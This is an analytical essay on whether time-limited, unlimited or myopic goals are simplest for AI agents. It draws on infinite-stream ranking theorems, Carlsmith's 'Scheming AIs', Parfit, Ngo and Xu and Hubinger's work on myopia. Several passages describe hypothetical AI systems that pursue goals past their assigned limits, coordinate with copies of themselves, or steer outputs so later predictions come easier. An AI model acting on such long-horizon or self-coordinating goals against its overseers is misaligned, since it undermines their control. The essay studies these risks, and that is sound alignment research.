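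Even a rule that can compare all the options may not identify a best one. In Lattimore and Hutter's cashing-in example, where waiting until step n yields n/(n + 1), every total is finite and the plain sum ranks the options correctly, but no step is best because a later one is always better. Similarly, in a growth model in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, delaying the benefits of an initial sacrifice a little longer always increases utility.

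Hutter is unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. It may matter little as long as the horizon is a very large number with a short description, such as his suggested 2^(2^16) steps, or it may be central to planning in any AI system. He conjectures, but hasn't proved, that the infinite limit is safe in environments where the effects of actions aren't spread too widely over time.

The large finite horizon is easy to write down and makes every total finite, but it wouldn't change much in the holiday example. If each step is a day, the agent takes its first day off after about the square root of its lifetime in days, which is 2^32,768 days, and the universe is only about five trillion days old. This is the right plan by the agent's own score, but over any period that people could observe, the agent would behave exactly like one that never rests.

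### Theorems about ranking infinite streams

Perhaps these are just clumsy rules, and a better one would rank every pair of streams sensibly while counting all times equally. Economists have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly with each entry in a stream standing for the well-being of one generation. Their theorems apply to any ranking, whether or not it involves a sum. They use the following conditions:

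- Completeness: of any two streams, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Finite anonymity: rearranging the rewards of finitely many steps leaves a stream exactly as good as before.
- Strong Pareto: raising the reward at one or more steps, and lowering none, makes a stream better.
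- Intermediate Pareto: raising the reward at infinitely many steps, and lowering none, makes a stream better, and a stream that is nowhere lower than another is at least as good.
- Weak Pareto: raising the reward at every step makes a stream better.
- Continuity: if a series of streams, each at least as good as y, gets arbitrarily close to x, then x is at least as good as y (and likewise for "at most as good"). The distance between two streams is the largest gap between them at any step.

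In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that simple postulates about a utility function over endless consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists the five postulates. Utility is continuous. It is also sensitive, meaning that changing consumption in the first period alone can change it. The ranking of first-period options doesn't depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later options doesn't depend on the first period. The ranking of programmes is stationary, so if two programmes have the same first period, deleting that period and moving the rest one period earlier doesn't change their ranking. Finally, there is a best programme and a worst one.

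*The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) gives Koopmans's tighter 1972 version of the result. This version keeps continuity, sensitivity and stationarity, and extends the independence condition to the first two periods taken together. It replaces the condition on best and worst programmes with the requirement that a programme with at least as much in every period is at least as good. Any complete, transitive ranking of bounded streams that meets these conditions is a discounted sum of utilities, with a discount factor gamma strictly between 0 and 1. The conditions rule out gamma = 1, but a designer who accepts them still has to choose a value for gamma.

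Continuity is incompatible with the undiscounted sum. The sum ranks one paperclip now as equal to a thousandth of a paperclip in each of a thousand periods, or a millionth in each of a million. As the amounts shrink, these streams get arbitrarily close to a stream of zeros, so by continuity, receiving nothing would have to be as good as receiving a paperclip.

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond, 1965) examines what several sets of axioms imply about impatience. Its best-known result is that, for streams with entries between 0 and 1, no complete and transitive ranking satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity together. The result does not require stationarity or independence between periods. Continuity is the easiest of the three conditions to give up because, as Lauwers observes, it depends on how we measure the distance between streams.

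In 1980 Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that without that requirement, a complete, transitive ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity. His proof starts from a cautious ranking, in which x beats y only if rearranging finitely many entries of x can make it nowhere below y and somewhere above it. This leaves most pairs unranked. By a general lemma about orderings, some complete ranking preserves all of the cautious ranking's comparisons.

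Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no numerical score can represent a ranking of this kind. They assumed strong Pareto and finite anonymity, without continuity. Streams of zeros and ones are enough to show why:

1. Label every step with a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every such fraction labels some step. (This is possible because the fractions can be put in a list.)
2. For each real number z between 0 and 1, let x(z) be the stream that pays 1 at every step labelled with a fraction below z, and 0 elsewhere. Adding one extra payment must raise its score, by strong Pareto.
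3. If w is larger than z, x(w) contains all the payments of x(z) and infinitely many more. We can move the extra payment from step 2 to one of those additional places without changing its value, so x(w) must still score higher.
4. Each z therefore has its own gap on the number line, between the score of x(z) and its score with the extra payment, and the gaps don't overlap. Every gap contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers z than there are fractions, which is a contradiction.

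This matters for description length because the goals being compared were written as programs that take a history and return a score. No real-valued function, however complicated, can rank all endless streams while respecting strong Pareto and treating times equally, so no such program can either.

### Existence without a description

Svensson's ranking needs no score, but Zame and Lauwers independently showed that it can't be described explicitly in another way either. Zame considered complete, transitive rankings of streams with entries between 0 and 1, assuming only finite anonymity and weak Pareto. For streams of zeros and ones, he used strong Pareto instead, while Lauwers needed only intermediate Pareto. Both proved that if such a ranking exists, so does a type of set that mathematicians can't construct explicitly. Zame's is a "non-measurable" set, which has no well-defined size. Lauwers's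 is a "non-Ramsey" set, which contains some but not all of the infinite subsets of every infinite set of natural numbers.

The lemma in Svensson's proof depends on the axiom of choice. Under this axiom, it is possible to pick one member from each set in any family of non-empty sets, even if nobody can state a rule for picking. The cautious ranking leaves infinitely many comparisons open, and the axiom guarantees that some consistent way of settling them all exists, but doesn't supply one. Lauwers recalls that the mathematician Hermann Weyl compared this kind of result to learning that a treasure exists but not where it is.

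Zame showed that an axiom weaker than the axiom of choice, though it covers nearly all of formal economics and classical analysis, isn't enough to prove that the ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can write down a formula for a ranking and prove from the standard axioms that it meets the conditions. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, later found a mistake in a preliminary theorem of Zame's but confirmed these results. They also showed that a complete ranking can order almost all pairs of streams without ties.

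A program is an explicit description, so a ranking that nobody can describe has no shortest program. "Count every moment equally and rank every stream" is a short sentence, but it only states conditions that a ranking should meet. The ranking would still have to include an answer for every comparison that the short formula r0 + r1 + r2 + … leaves undecided.

The theorems apply only to rankings that must cover every possible stream, including ones that no program could generate. If an agent considers only streams that programs can generate, we can list them all, go through the pairs in order, and settle each open comparison in favour of whichever stream comes first in the list. This defines a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, without the axiom of choice. But the order of the list depends on the programming language, so the goal would contain countless arbitrary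 preferences that have nothing to do with paperclips. An agent also couldn't run this procedure, because some of the comparisons depend on whether another program ever stops.

"Equally" is also ambiguous. Finite anonymity allows us to rearrange only finitely many steps. If we allow every rearrangement, a stream with a reward of 1 on 99 of every 100 steps and 0 on the rest is exactly as good as one with a reward of 1 on only 1 of every 100, because each contains infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros. Lauwers discusses an intermediate condition that allows rearrangements within blocks of a fixed length, such as swapping every odd step with the even step after it. This condition is compatible with strong Pareto, but not with strong Pareto and stationarity together. A designer who wants all times to count equally has to choose among these conditions.

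### Finite futures, partial rankings and bounded utility

The simplest reply is that the future may be finite. Hutter remarks that in practice an agent's lifetime is always large but finite. If no reward can arrive after some last step, the undiscounted sum is finite and the goal needs nothing added. Information about when that step occurs belongs to the agent's world model, so it doesn't lengthen the goal.

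However, the agent would have to be certain that the total is bounded, not just that life will end. A comment on the forum post *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* gives the example of someone who lives 2 years with probability 1/2, 4 years with probability 1/4, 8 years with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected lifespan, which is therefore infinite. A simplicity prior over lifetimes has a worse version of this problem, because it gives a lifetime of 2^(2^n) steps not much less weight than a lifetime of n steps.

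A constant risk of destruction at each step would keep the expected total finite, much like a discount factor, but an agent might be able to reduce the risk. If it faces a 1/4 chance of destruction in the first year and halves the risk every year after that, it has about a 58% chance of surviving forever. If it makes one paperclip a year, its expected total is then infinite. An agent that counts all times equally would have a strong reason to look for such a plan. The risk of destruction therefore makes the undiscounted sum a complete specification for some sets of beliefs, but is least reliable for this purpose when the agent is capable enough to reduce that risk.

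Another reply is that a ranking doesn't have to be complete. An agent needs to compare only the options it has, and Lauwers argues that the sensible starting point is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. Overtaking is a partial ordering and can be stated in a short clause. It is harder to judge how often it would fail to rank two options. If the rewards in both streams are independent random draws from the same range, the stream with the higher running total keeps changing, and overtaking almost never ranks one above the other. Real options often differ more systematically, as the two factories do.

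With a partial ordering, the goal also needs a rule for when two options are unranked or no option is best. "Take the first acceptable option" might need only a few bits, but "acceptable" needs a definition, and in the cashing-in example that definition would determine when the agent stops waiting. A rough choice of discount factor takes about six bits, plus an instruction to multiply by it. The overtaking clause and a fallback rule could easily take as many. I can't reliably tell which specification is shorter, because the choice of description language can change such small numbers so much.

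The remaining reply is to replace the sum with a bounded score for the whole history. If N is the total number of paperclips ever made, the score could be N/(N + 1), or 1 if N is infinite. This score treats all times alike, uses no dates and is always finite. But it is 1 for both factories, so it doesn't solve the original problem. Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that any score that counts all times equally must violate strong Pareto somewhere, and this one violates it for endless streams.

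A bounded score also has a scale, measured in paperclips instead of steps. With N/(N + 1), an agent would prefer 99 paperclips for certain to a 98% chance of infinitely many. With N/(N + 10^30), it would take the gamble. The designer has to choose the scale, and specifying it roughly takes a few bits, much as it does for gamma.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used a related device in their 2007 definition of machine intelligence. They left out the discount and considered only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1, whatever the agent does. This rules out an environment that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but allows one that gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, where the rewards shrink just as they would under a discount factor of 1/2. The objective is then a plain sum, and each environment's reward rule has to specify how the rewards are spread over time. Kim and Lee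 keep an explicit discount in their universal agent, with a fixed discount factor gamma below 1. They multiply the discounted sum by 1 − gamma, which keeps the total between 0 and 1 when each reward is in that range.

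## The argument that a time limit is an extra clause

The undiscounted sum can't rank every pair of futures, but a goal without a time limit can still seem like the simple case, with a limit as something added to it. Carlsmith gives an informal version of this view in *Scheming AIs*. He writes that goals "don't come with temporal limitations by default", and that making an AI system indifferent to what happens after some point takes extra work, which its developers may not know how to do.

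Carlsmith's example is a system that learns to solve maths problems and gets five minutes for each. Solving the problem it is given seems a natural goal for it to learn, and it may still have that goal if the five minutes run out before it finds a solution. It might spend the five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, if that seemed more likely to succeed than working on the problem itself, though training would penalise that choice. Carlsmith compares such a system to people who discount the future only because it is uncertain or beyond their influence.

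As a claim about description length, the argument runs like this:

1. A goal names a kind of outcome, such as a solved problem or a paperclip.
2. Naming the outcome doesn't require mentioning any time.
3. An agent whose goal mentions no time cares about the outcome whenever it happens. To make the agent indifferent after some time, we have to add something to the goal.
4. Additions cost bits.
5. So the unlimited goal is simpler than any version with a limit.

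Carlsmith is talking about extra work in training and doesn't count bits here, so his version doesn't include the premise that additions require more bits. Without that premise, the argument is irrelevant to a simplicity prior.

### What a goal means when it mentions no time

People constantly leave timing out of instructions, and they don't always mean the same thing when they do. "Open the window" means now, "don't touch the stove" means always, and "learn French" means at some point. The grammar is the same in each case, so the listener works out the timing from what they know about windows, stoves and French.

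A program can't rely on the listener in this way. Let S(t) mean that a solution to the maths problem exists t minutes after the system receives it. S(t) can be false at one time and true at another, so we have to specify which times matter before it can serve as a goal. Here are four ways to do that.

| Goal | Formula | Does a solution an hour late count? | Is there a reason to preserve a solution? |
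|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at some time | S(t) for some t | yes | no |
| Solved for as long as possible | the number of t with S(t) | yes | yes |
| Solved within five minutes | S(t) for some t up to 5 | no | no |
| Solved now | S(now) | no | no |

Carlsmith's example fits the top row best. The endless paperclip goal is more like the row below, because it adds up a quantity over all times. Neither has a time limit, but they lead to different behaviour. An agent that wants the problem solved at some time has nothing left to do once it has a proof, whereas one that counts the minutes during which a solution exists has a reason to copy the proof and guard the copies.

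Every formula in the table adds something to S. "For some t" is a quantifier, which a program has to include just as it has to include a deadline. The five-minute goal is the "at some time" goal plus "up to 5", so here the limit is an extra clause. But "solved now" has no quantifier and instead needs a way to pick out the present, so it isn't a longer version of "solved at some time". The extra-clause argument therefore gives a reason to think that unlimited goals are simpler than goals with deadlines, but not that they are simpler than goals about the present.

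The result also depends on what the basic terms of the language describe. If they describe whole histories, "the number of paperclips ever made" could be a single term, and we would have to add a time limit. If they describe momentary states, the shortest expression might be "the number of paperclips there are", and we would need extra symbols to extend it to other times. The premise that a goal that mentions no time covers all times is plausible in a language of histories, but it assumes much of what the argument is supposed to prove.

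### Goals about how to act

Some goals don't name an outcome. Carlsmith points out that a system might care about giving a user an honest reply without caring about anything the reply leads to. It would be indifferent to the future "even absent some explicit temporal discount". This indifference doesn't depend on a clause about time, so a simplicity prior has no such clause to penalize.

An honest system of this kind might follow its rule for a thousand years. At each step it answers honestly, and it never considers whether a lie now would produce more honesty later. How long a rule applies is therefore separate from how far ahead it makes an agent look. To give the system a goal with an unlimited horizon, we would have to replace "answer honestly" with something longer, like "bring about as many honest answers as possible, at any time". That goal would favour a lie today if it led to two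 honest answers tomorrow.

Goals like this aren't rare. Carlsmith gives the example that developers might train a system to follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way, which at least partly describes how to act. But "helpful" could also refer to outcomes, since a user who asks for help with a garden presumably wants the plants to be alive next year. So the extra-clause argument applies to only some parts of such a goal.

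### Whether a date always takes extra words

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" casts doubt on the idea that mentioning a date always makes a description longer. In a simplified version from Dorst (2014), *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, something is "grue" at a given time if it is green and the time is before a chosen future date, or blue and the time is after that date. Every emerald anyone has seen so far was green at the time, and so was also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are always green" and "all emeralds are always grue" equally well, although the second implies that emeralds will be blue after the date.

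The obvious objection is that the definition of "grue" contains a date and the definition of "green" doesn't. Goodman replied by adding a partner term, "bleen", for things that are blue before the date and green after it. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as grue before the date and bleen after it. Dorst quotes Goodman's conclusion that "qualitativeness is an entirely relative matter", which means that whether a term seems to refer to a time depends on the words we start with.

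Whether a time limit adds a clause to a goal depends on the language used to state it. Suppose a language has the word "earlyclip" for a paperclip made by midnight on 31 December and "lateclip" for one made afterwards, but no word for paperclips in general. The goal "make earlyclips" then has a deadline but no time clause. The unlimited goal is "make earlyclips or lateclips", which doesn't mention a date either but has an extra clause, so the deadline version is simpler in this language.

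Hardly anyone thinks the two vocabularies are equally good. In *Proving Grue's Temporality* (2008), a discussion on a philosophy blog, one participant argues that all sides can agree that predictions should use the neutral term, so a speaker who admits that "grue" is relative to time has in effect conceded. There is also a practical difference, since a camera can sort green objects from blue ones without a clock but would need the date to sort grue objects from bleen ones. Similarly, no one could find the earlyclips in a box of identical paperclips by looking. For an agent with senses like ours, a deadline requires extra information, whatever we call the things it applies to.

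But not every reference to a time is suspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of events within 30 milliseconds of the big bang, a concept that depends on position in time and is useful in cosmology.

Goodman's solution was that "green" is better for making predictions because people have so often used it to make them. He called this entrenchment. Dorst notes that philosophers tend to think a word's history is too accidental to support a theory of good reasoning. But accidents of history may be what matters for the description length of a trained agent's goals. If the agent's goal is a pointer to a concept in its world model, the concepts it happens to have learned determine which goals are short to describe.

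Carlsmith describes a toy version in which a model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with "pleasure" at position 15 and the Japanese aesthetic idea of "wabi-sabi" at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes about 4 bits and the second about 17. If a system that runs a shop had "today's sales" at position 1,000 and "sales at any time" at position 50,000, specifying the time-limited concept would take about 10 bits and the unlimited one about 16. Carlsmith doubts that we should rely on this picture, and nobody knows whether real networks work this way. But ordinary concepts often have a time limit built in, as "quarterly profit" and "punctual" do. An agent that already has such a concept doesn't have to build it from a timeless concept and a date.

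### Arbitrary limits and long descriptions

The extra-clause argument may be appealing partly because of a separate idea, that caring about an outcome at one time and not at another is arbitrary. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a man who cares about every part of his future except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he minds pain as much as anyone does, but he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about who will suffer. Parfit calls his preference irrational because the fact that the agony will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

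Parfit also imagines a man with something closer to a time horizon, who cares equally about the next 12 months and half as much about everything later. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, since the three weeks count as only one and a half. Parfit objects that the man's concern "draws an arbitrary line". It also has the fault of any sliding horizon, because two months later both ordeals are less than a year away and the man wishes he had chosen the shorter one.

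For an agent that already has a calendar, describing indifference to one day of the week takes less than 3 bits, and describing a rough horizon takes about 6, whether the cut-off is sharp or gradual. Yet in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit finds the sharp cut-off much easier to criticise than the ordinary human tendency to care less about things the further off they are. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he rejects the ordinary tendency too, but still considers indifference to Tuesdays "more obviously arbitrary". A baker who wants to finish a cake in time for a wedding, however, has a good reason for the deadline, so it makes the goal longer to describe without making it arbitrary.

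The same distinction between being arbitrary and taking long to describe appears in the philosophical debate about "temporal neutrality", the view that a rational person gives equal weight to all times in their life. The Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that "equal and impartial concern for all parts of one's conscious life" was perhaps the most prominent element in the common notion of the rational pursuit of pleasure. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, replies that Sidgwick was almost certainly wrong about the common notion, because most of us have firm preferences that conflict with temporal neutrality.

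Greene recently defended neutrality in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. Greene's example is a preference reversal like the one with $100 and $110. You want one cookie now rather than two tomorrow, but a week ahead you would wait the extra day for two. A neutralist already objects to your choosing the single cookie because it comes sooner, while many economists object only to the reversal. Craig Callender, to whom Greene is responding, thinks that both choices can be rational. He argues that nobody has a "pure" time preference anyway, because delay always brings other changes, such as ageing. Greene answers that a preference is arbitrary if nearness influences it at all, even if other things do too. Greene thinks the dispute is ultimately about whether we can ever criticise the content of a preference.

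According to Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, the charge of arbitrariness assumes that a rational agent's preferences ignore differences that give no reason to prefer one thing to another. This requires preferences to have reasons, which is different from requiring them to be coherent. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is incoherent, but someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason isn't. Followers of David Hume say that basic desires need no reasons. On other views, a desire can supply its own reason, so a man who hates having pain on Mondays is better off having it on a Tuesday because he prefers it. Podgorski concludes that the charge succeeds only if we reject several popular views of this kind.

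Even if the argument for temporal neutrality succeeds, its conclusion is about what a rational agent should want, and a goal's weight under a simplicity prior doesn't depend on whether there are good reasons to hold it. Neutrality also doesn't require an infinite horizon. For example, someone who gives equal weight to every year of their own life has a goal that ends when they die.

One could extend that goal with what Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, considers the best argument for neutrality, that a pain is no less painful because it comes later. He points out that a pain is also no less painful because it is someone else's. So anyone who uses this argument to drop the limits on time has no obvious way to keep the limits on whose pain counts.

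Parfit also shows that people aren't neutral between past and future. A patient wakes up in hospital, unable to remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or is due to have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, because it would be over. *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* observes that critics have called this bias and the bias towards the near arbitrary in different ways. A bias towards the near also changes what an agent does, while leaving past paperclips out of its objective usually doesn't.

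### Whether reflection removes time limits

An agent that starts with short-term aims might still drop the time limits after reflecting on them. Carlsmith describes how this could happen to a system trained to collect gold coins. Training first gives it only a jumble of habits and desires that favour getting coins. It later reflects on these, tries to make them coherent, and decides that what it "really wants" is as many gold coins as possible over all time. In this story, the system never had a definite goal with a time limit, and its goal gets a definite horizon only through reflection.

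People who adopt very long-term goals after studying ethics are a loose human parallel, and Carlsmith notes that they sometimes defend their views as simpler. He doubts that this tells us much about what to expect from AI systems. Plenty of people never reflect in this way and are no worse at other intellectual tasks. Those who do often still choose to focus on the short term, and an agent whose impulses mostly concern nearby targets might do the same. Carlsmith also worries that, because many people who work on AI alignment care a great deal about the far future, they may assume that any rational agent would end up planning over trillions of years.

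In the essay *Value systematization*, AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes a process in which an agent comes to represent its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of relativity. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Sidgwick (1907) had already presented utilitarianism in *The Methods of Ethics* as the "scientifically complete and systematically reflective form" of ordinary morality. He compared the transition to the way a practical craft develops from trained instinct into applied science.

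Ngo's agent trades off simplicity against what he calls conservatism, which means preserving the values it already has. Suppose the coin collector has always worked in five-minute rounds, and someone offers it ten coins now or twenty next week. If it is already indifferent to next week's coins, removing the limit would make it give up ten coins it wants for twenty it doesn't, so conservatism is a reason to keep the limit. If it has no attitude to next week's coins, removing the limit overrides none of its existing values. Whether the agent would favour the unlimited goal on reflection therefore depends on what its original goal implied about later times, and the extra-clause argument also relies on an assumption about this.

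The idea that reflection favours broader goals has some merit. Ngo argues that a value such as getting high reward has no clear meaning once training stops, and expects systematisation to favour values that are well defined in more situations. A time limit that referred to a training round would have the same weakness. But "within a minute of the request" and "answer honestly" both make sense outside training. The unlimited sum is also undefined in some cases when the future is endless, so an agent that wants its values to apply everywhere might have a reason to keep some limit.

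Ngo also describes an opposite process, "value concretization", in which values become narrower. An AI system that values acquiring resources, and is then trained only where money is the sole resource, might come to value only money if that is simpler. In the same way, a desire for coins at any time could narrow to a desire for coins in the current round. Ngo expects AI systems to be more conservative than people, because the human brain is much more limited in size and data and so needs simplicity more. He warns against relying too much on human morality as a guide, since people systematise their moral views much more than their other preferences, such as their taste in food, which they rarely feel any need to systematise.

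Even in morality and prudence, reflection hasn't led people to agree about time. Well over a century after Sidgwick, Greene and Callender still disagree about whether a rational person may care less about later pleasures, and Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the major arguments on both sides.

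## The argument that goals about the present are simplest

"Solved now" isn't a longer version of "solved at some time", so a goal about the present could turn out to be the shortest of all. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. Whenever an agent acts, it has its present input to hand and is about to produce an output.
2. A goal that scores only that output can refer to it directly, without a date, a clock or a number.
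3. A goal that also counts later steps needs an instruction to add up scores over time.
4. Every instruction takes bits.
5. So the strictly myopic goal, which scores only the present act, has the shortest description.

Of the six objectives compared earlier, the present-step objective needed a way to identify "now" and a length for each step. According to the argument, neither makes the objective more complex to specify, because the system that runs the agent already determines both. A program that reads an input, picks an output and repeats doesn't need code specifying which pass it is on or how long a pass takes.

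The premise about adding up is shakier, because it depends on what else the machinery contains.

| What the agent already has | What the present-step goal adds | What the endless goal adds |
|---|---|---|
| a rule that rates each possible output and picks the best | nothing | a prediction of what follows, and a sum over time |
| a planner that predicts whole histories and rates each one | a way to pick out the present step | a sum over time, or nothing if "total" is a ready-made term |

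A thermostat is like the top row, since it compares only the present temperature with a target. A route planner is more like the bottom row. It rates complete journeys, so making it rate only the next turn would take an extra instruction. An agent capable enough to be a concern probably already has some kind of planner. For such an agent, the myopic goal saves at most the instruction to sum over time steps, and it may need an equally long instruction to isolate the present step.

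### "Now" from inside and outside

Philosophers call words like "now", "here" and "I" indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and knows that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he gets up and goes. He believed all along that the meeting starts at noon, so that belief can't explain why he moved. He moved because he came to believe that it starts now.

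No description of the time can replace "now" here. If we substitute "noon", we also have to assume that the professor believes it is now noon, which uses "now" again. Perry makes the same point about place with two lost campers who trust the same guidebook. They could agree on every sentence in it and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside.

"Now" can't be derived from any amount of dated information, but that needn't make it hard to specify, because the professor doesn't have to derive it that way. Perry observes that someone who thinks "it is now time to rake the leaves" needn't have any concept that uniquely fits that time. They only need to be in the right state at the right moment. All the professors who have ever thought "the meeting is starting now" were in the same kind of state, although they were thinking about different times.

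A program works in much the same way. Suppose an agent runs for 2^20 steps, a little over a million. Someone with a complete log of the run needs 20 bits to specify one particular step, but the agent needs none to act at that step, because it runs the same code on every pass and "this output" always refers to the current one. An outsider could also describe the goal with a general rule, such as "at every step, choose the output that scores best at that step", but that rule needs a variable for the step and a quantifier.

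In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) explains what the outside description leaves out. He imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis concludes that some knowledge is about one's own place in the world, rather than about what the world is like.

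Lewis extends this to desires. He knew that he would finish the year's graduate admissions on a certain Wednesday and would then sit by the fire thinking "Thank goodness that's over!" He would be pleased that the work was now behind him, not that it ended on that date, which he had known for some time. Lewis describes such desires using "centered" worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked point or inhabitant. He finds that decision theory hardly changes, except that probabilities and utilities apply to centered worlds instead of plain ones.

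In these terms, an endless paperclip goal is a function of the history alone, while a present-step goal is a function of the history and a marked point. The two ways of counting bits differ over whether the goal's text must specify that point. If it must, "now" takes 20 bits in the million-step example. If the program instead receives the point as an input when it runs, "now" adds no bits. The second count seems right for an agent's goal, because an agent is always running at some particular moment.

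But even if marking the present adds no length to a goal, the present-step goal isn't necessarily shorter than the endless goal, which never needed the mark. Lewis points out that a desire about the world as a whole is a special case of a desire about one's place in it, so a language for goals about marked points can also express goals that ignore the mark. Not counting the mark removes a disadvantage of the myopic goal and the sliding horizon, but whether the myopic goal is then the shortest still depends on the sum.

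Cappelen and Dever rejected Perry's thesis in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013). Perry responded in *Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, and *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* discusses his response. But the argument about description length depends only on a much weaker point, which is that a running program can use its present input without describing when the input arrived, as every thermostat does.

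### Time-limited myopia

Alignment researchers are interested in goals about the present because they hope that an agent that never gives up anything now for a later gain will have little reason to deceive anyone. In *Open Problems in Myopia* (2021), Mark Xu and Hubinger call an agent "time-limited myopic" if it has a time discount rate of zero, by which they mean that gamma is 0. (Economists use "a discount rate of zero" for the opposite case, in which later rewards lose no weight.) Their standard example is an agent that imitates a person. It would never offer someone an oversimplified plan just because someone following it would be easier to imitate later.

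Definitions of myopia vary in how long the present lasts. LessWrong's *Myopia* page defines a perfectly myopic agent as one that optimises only for the current query or task. A language model may write a 500-word reply to one query, and if its goal covers the whole reply, it has a reason to choose a first sentence that sets up the last one. Only a single pass of the program can serve as the present without further specification. A goal that covers a longer stretch must also specify which passes belong together.

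Even with a single pass, the formula r0 doesn't fully determine what the agent will do. Xu and Hubinger imagine a button that gives the agent 1 point in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the present episode should press it. But if it presses in every episode, each episode scores 1 − 10 = −9, and if it never presses, each scores 0. An agent that believes its earlier selves reasoned exactly as it is reasoning now may treat its own choice as evidence of theirs, conclude that not pressing goes with a better score for itself, and leave the button alone. It then behaves as if it cared about the next episode, although its goal gives that episode no weight.

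To rule this out, a designer must also specify a decision procedure that ignores such links between an agent and its copies. Xu and Hubinger list requirements for this procedure, including that the agent always betray copies of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, but they don't have a finished version. Standard causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, meets several of their requirements, but an agent that uses it would have a reason to rewrite itself to make deals of this kind. An agent with an undiscounted goal doesn't need this restriction to behave consistently here, because it leaves the button alone anyway.

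Being able to refer to "now" also doesn't tell an agent what time it is. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake all through the night of 13–14 February 1978. At 3:49 a.m. he can think about "now" without knowing that it is 3:49. Xu and Hubinger show how this kind of ignorance can affect a myopic agent. In another version of their example, pressing the button earns 1 point but takes 10 from every agent at a step later than 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at should not press the button if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. Its best action therefore depends on its estimate of the step count, even though its goal concerns only the present.

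A myopic goal can also take a lot of information to specify. Xu and Hubinger note that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal. For example, a goal could award a point for each action that matches the next entry in a stored list. If the list contains 2^20 arbitrary yes-or-no choices, writing it down takes about a million bits. The part of the goal that deals with time is tiny, but the rule for scoring the present action can be arbitrarily long, and it can even include an estimate of long-run value.

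### The goal of predicting the next token

The best-known candidate for a short myopic goal is the one developers use for the first stage of training a language model. The model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its error, called cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives 3 bits.

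In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider models whose actual goal is to predict well. They assume such a predictor is myopic, meaning it makes the best prediction it can at each step and doesn't choose early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. A non-myopic predictor that could influence the text might fill it with repetitions, because "the the the the" is easy to continue.

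*Making inner alignment as easy as possible* argues that the goal of minimising prediction error is very short. Like Carlsmith, it measures a goal's length given a good world model. Prediction is hard almost entirely because modelling the world is hard, and any capable model has to do that whatever its goal. The goal only has to add an instruction to minimise the error, which should be "almost trivial to encode". The chapter concludes that the prediction goal is about as simple as the simplest possible long-term goals. "Satisfy human preferences" is much longer even with a perfect world model, because the goal has to specify how to work out human preferences from basic facts about the world.

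If they are right, this goal only ties with the simplest long-term goals, whereas the argument about the present needs it to be simpler. The goal is short mainly because of its target, prediction error, and not its time horizon. Hubinger and colleagues list several things that a language model might turn out to be internally, including an agent that minimises its cross-entropy loss and an agent that maximises its long-run predictive accuracy. Those two could share the same measure of error. "Minimise the error on this token" and "minimise the total error on all tokens" differ only in whether the errors are summed, so an agent that looks far ahead can have an equally short target.

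### Specifying the camera

Hubinger and colleagues then complicate their own argument. A predictor predicts what some instrument, which they call its "camera", will record, rather than the world itself. For a language model, the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into training data. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, a developer collects and filters it, and software cuts it into tokens.

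A model can learn how the world was mapped to the data in its training examples, but it is difficult to extend that mapping to new cases. Several data streams might fit the text so far, or the model might have to predict text from a situation in which no people are left to collect any. Different mapping rules can agree on every training example and disagree about these cases, so a prediction goal has to contain enough information to choose between the rules.

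Like Lewis's gods, a model could have all the facts about the world and still be unable to identify which of the many text streams in it is the one it is supposed to predict. The input provides evidence, but the model needs a rule for using it. Hubinger and colleagues think the simplest rule is to consider every data stream anywhere that could have produced the input and weigh each by how likely it is. This includes streams inside computer simulations, so the model might predict what a simulation would show it instead of what the physical data would. To avoid this, the goal has to limit the search to physical cameras, which takes extra bits to specify.

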